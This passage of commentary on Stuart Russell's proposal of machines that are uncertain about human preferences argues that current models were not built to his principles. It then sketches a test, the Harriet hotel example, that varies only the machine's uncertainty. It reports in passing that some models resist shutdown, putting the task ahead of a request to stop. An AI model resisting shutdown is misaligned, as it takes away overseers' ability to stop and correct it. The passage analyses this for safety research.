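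None of this tests Russell's proposal, because nobody built these models to follow his principles. They have no explicit prior over what the user wants, and they weren't designed to treat a shutdown request as evidence about it. Their resistance to shutdown supports his warning that a system trained to complete tasks may put the task ahead of a request to stop, but it doesn't show what a machine uncertain about the user's preferences would do. A model's compliance doesn't show that Russell is right either, because the model may just have learned to follow clear instructions.

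A proper test would vary only the machine's uncertainty. If Harriet occasionally makes mistakes, a machine that worked as Russell describes should let her decide about a hotel when it is very unsure what the hotel is worth to her, and should not ask when it is nearly certain she would like it. A machine that stopped whenever she told it to would fail this test, even though it would pass an ordinary shutdown test.
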